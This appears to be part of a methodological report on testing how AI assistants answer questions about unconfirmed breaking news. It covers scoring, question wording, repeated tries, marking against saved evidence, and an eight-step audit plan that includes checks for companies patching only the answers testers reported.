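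An assistant that believes every report scores −100 after an hour, and so does one that denies every report, even though each will turn out to be right half the time. Neither gets credit for being right, because it had no good reason for its answers.

A test could ask an assistant about 100 breaking news reports after an hour, when none has been settled, and again after a day, when authoritative sources have settled 70 of them. An assistant that always called the reports unconfirmed would score 100 the first time and 30 the second, while one that followed the evidence would score 100 both times. A test that stopped after an hour couldn't tell the two assistants apart.

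The equal split between real and false reports is artificial, and so are the penalties. The tester should therefore publish separate counts for real and false reports, so that readers can apply the mix they expect and decide how much worse a false denial is than an unnecessary hedge.

### Wording and repeated runs

NewsGuard words its test questions in innocent, leading and malign ways, and critics have objected that the last two are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is deliberate, because some real users arrive with assumptions or bad intentions. That is a good reason to include such questions, but not to average their results with those from innocent ones, so testers should report the results for each wording separately.

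For deaths, the leading questions should include some that encourage an assistant to confirm a death, such as "When did Tobias Wrenfield die?", and some that encourage it to deny one, such as "Why are people pretending that Tobias Wrenfield is dead?" The second kind is of little use in tests built on hoaxes.

Assistants can also answer the same question differently each time. If one gives a false denial on 10% of tries, a tester who asks once will miss the problem 90% of the time. Asking 10 times reduces the chance of missing it to about 35%, and asking 20 times reduces it to about 12%. The tries need to be close together, because a new page published between them could change the answer.

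Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Humanity's First Exam* that a model's score on a single try can overstate its reliability. They gave 18 models simple problems in groups of four related prompts. The best five models got 96–98% right on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four tries across a group. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so the figures are weak evidence about how models handle breaking news.

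In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The models answered many of the questions accurately, but some presented outdated information as current, and one abandoned a previously coherent answer. The questions covered subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, on which official sources already existed. With a new event, asking once a day would make it hard to tell whether an answer changed because of random variation or because the evidence had changed. Asking each question several times at each point would separate the two.

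### Marking the answers

Reference answers go out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the errors in the existing question sets they had used and found that 76% arose because the true answer had changed since it was written down. In another 10%, the source page no longer supported the answer. Each reference answer about a new event therefore needs a time attached, since "unconfirmed" may be right at 8 pm but wrong an hour later.

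Test questions also go out of date. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, with no internet access, correctly answered 74.3% of the questions in FreshQA, an older test of current knowledge, but only 20.5% of *LiveNewsBench*'s newer questions. A high score on an old test may show only that the model learned the answers in training.

People can mark answers on a large scale. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. Having models mark answers is much cheaper, and models usually agree with each other on simple decisions. When Suzgun and colleagues had three models mark 850 free-text answers as right or wrong, all three gave the same verdict on 94.7%. Models agreed far less often when they classified the causes of errors.

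Models used to mark answers can all agree and still be wrong. If their training data stop before an event, they might all mark a true report of it as false. The tester should therefore give each marking model the saved evidence and the reference answer. People should then mark a random sample of the answers, including some on which all the models agreed.

Companies may fix only the answers that a tester reports, as Microsoft did with Bing after NPR's test, so their products look better if anyone repeats that test. An auditor can prevent this by keeping some questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust results they can't fully check. Full Fact, by contrast, promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full. An auditor could publish old questions while introducing new ones, which would let outsiders check past tests without revealing the next one.

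*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. A similar setup might let an auditor keep questions secret from the company being tested. It would suit tests on a closed web better than live questioning, because live questioning requires the assistant to send its queries to an outside search engine.

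### A test plan

An AI laboratory or an outside auditor could combine these designs as follows. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Fix the rules.** Before the first question, the tester writes down which events qualify, how to word the questions and how to mark the answers, and gives a dated copy to a third party.
2. **Start with a closed web.** The tester writes 50 pairs of stories, each with identical early pages and opposite endings. They cover private people, celebrities, attacks and disasters, in at least three languages. The tester asks about each story at ten minutes, two hours, one day and one week, using three wordings and ten tries. This produces 12,000 answers per assistant, which is affordable because software can run the whole test.
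3. **Move to real events.** Over three months, the tester takes the first 100 reports that pass the threshold for a rise in searches, including reports that turn out to be false. Software saves the search results and pages every half hour and asks all the assistants at the same moments. Three tries are enough here, to avoid flooding the search engine with a private person's name.
4. **Use the public product.** If the tester reaches the models through developer channels, at least a sample of the questions should go through the ordinary app or website as well. The tester should record the date and any version number shown.
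5. **Mark the answers against the saved evidence.** Two people who don't know how the story ended decide what the evidence supported at each time. Models mark most of the answers, and people check a sample. A laboratory can also see whether the assistant searched and what it read, so it can use Hu and colleagues' procedure to find the step that failed.
6. **Report the errors separately.** The tester publishes the rates of false confirmation, false denial and unnecessary hedging by language, type of event and time since the first report. With 100 events and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Asking about the same event ten times doesn't reduce this nearly as much as adding more events.
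7. **Save the best events for replay.** The stored pages and rankings let the laboratory try a new version of its assistant on the same events, as long as the version's training data end before they happened.
8. **Check what the company fixed.** The tester sends the company a third of the failed questions and keeps the rest secret. A month later, the tester runs both groups again with the stored pages and adds a new set of live events. If only the questions that the company received have improved, it has fixed those answers and left the underlying behaviour as it was.
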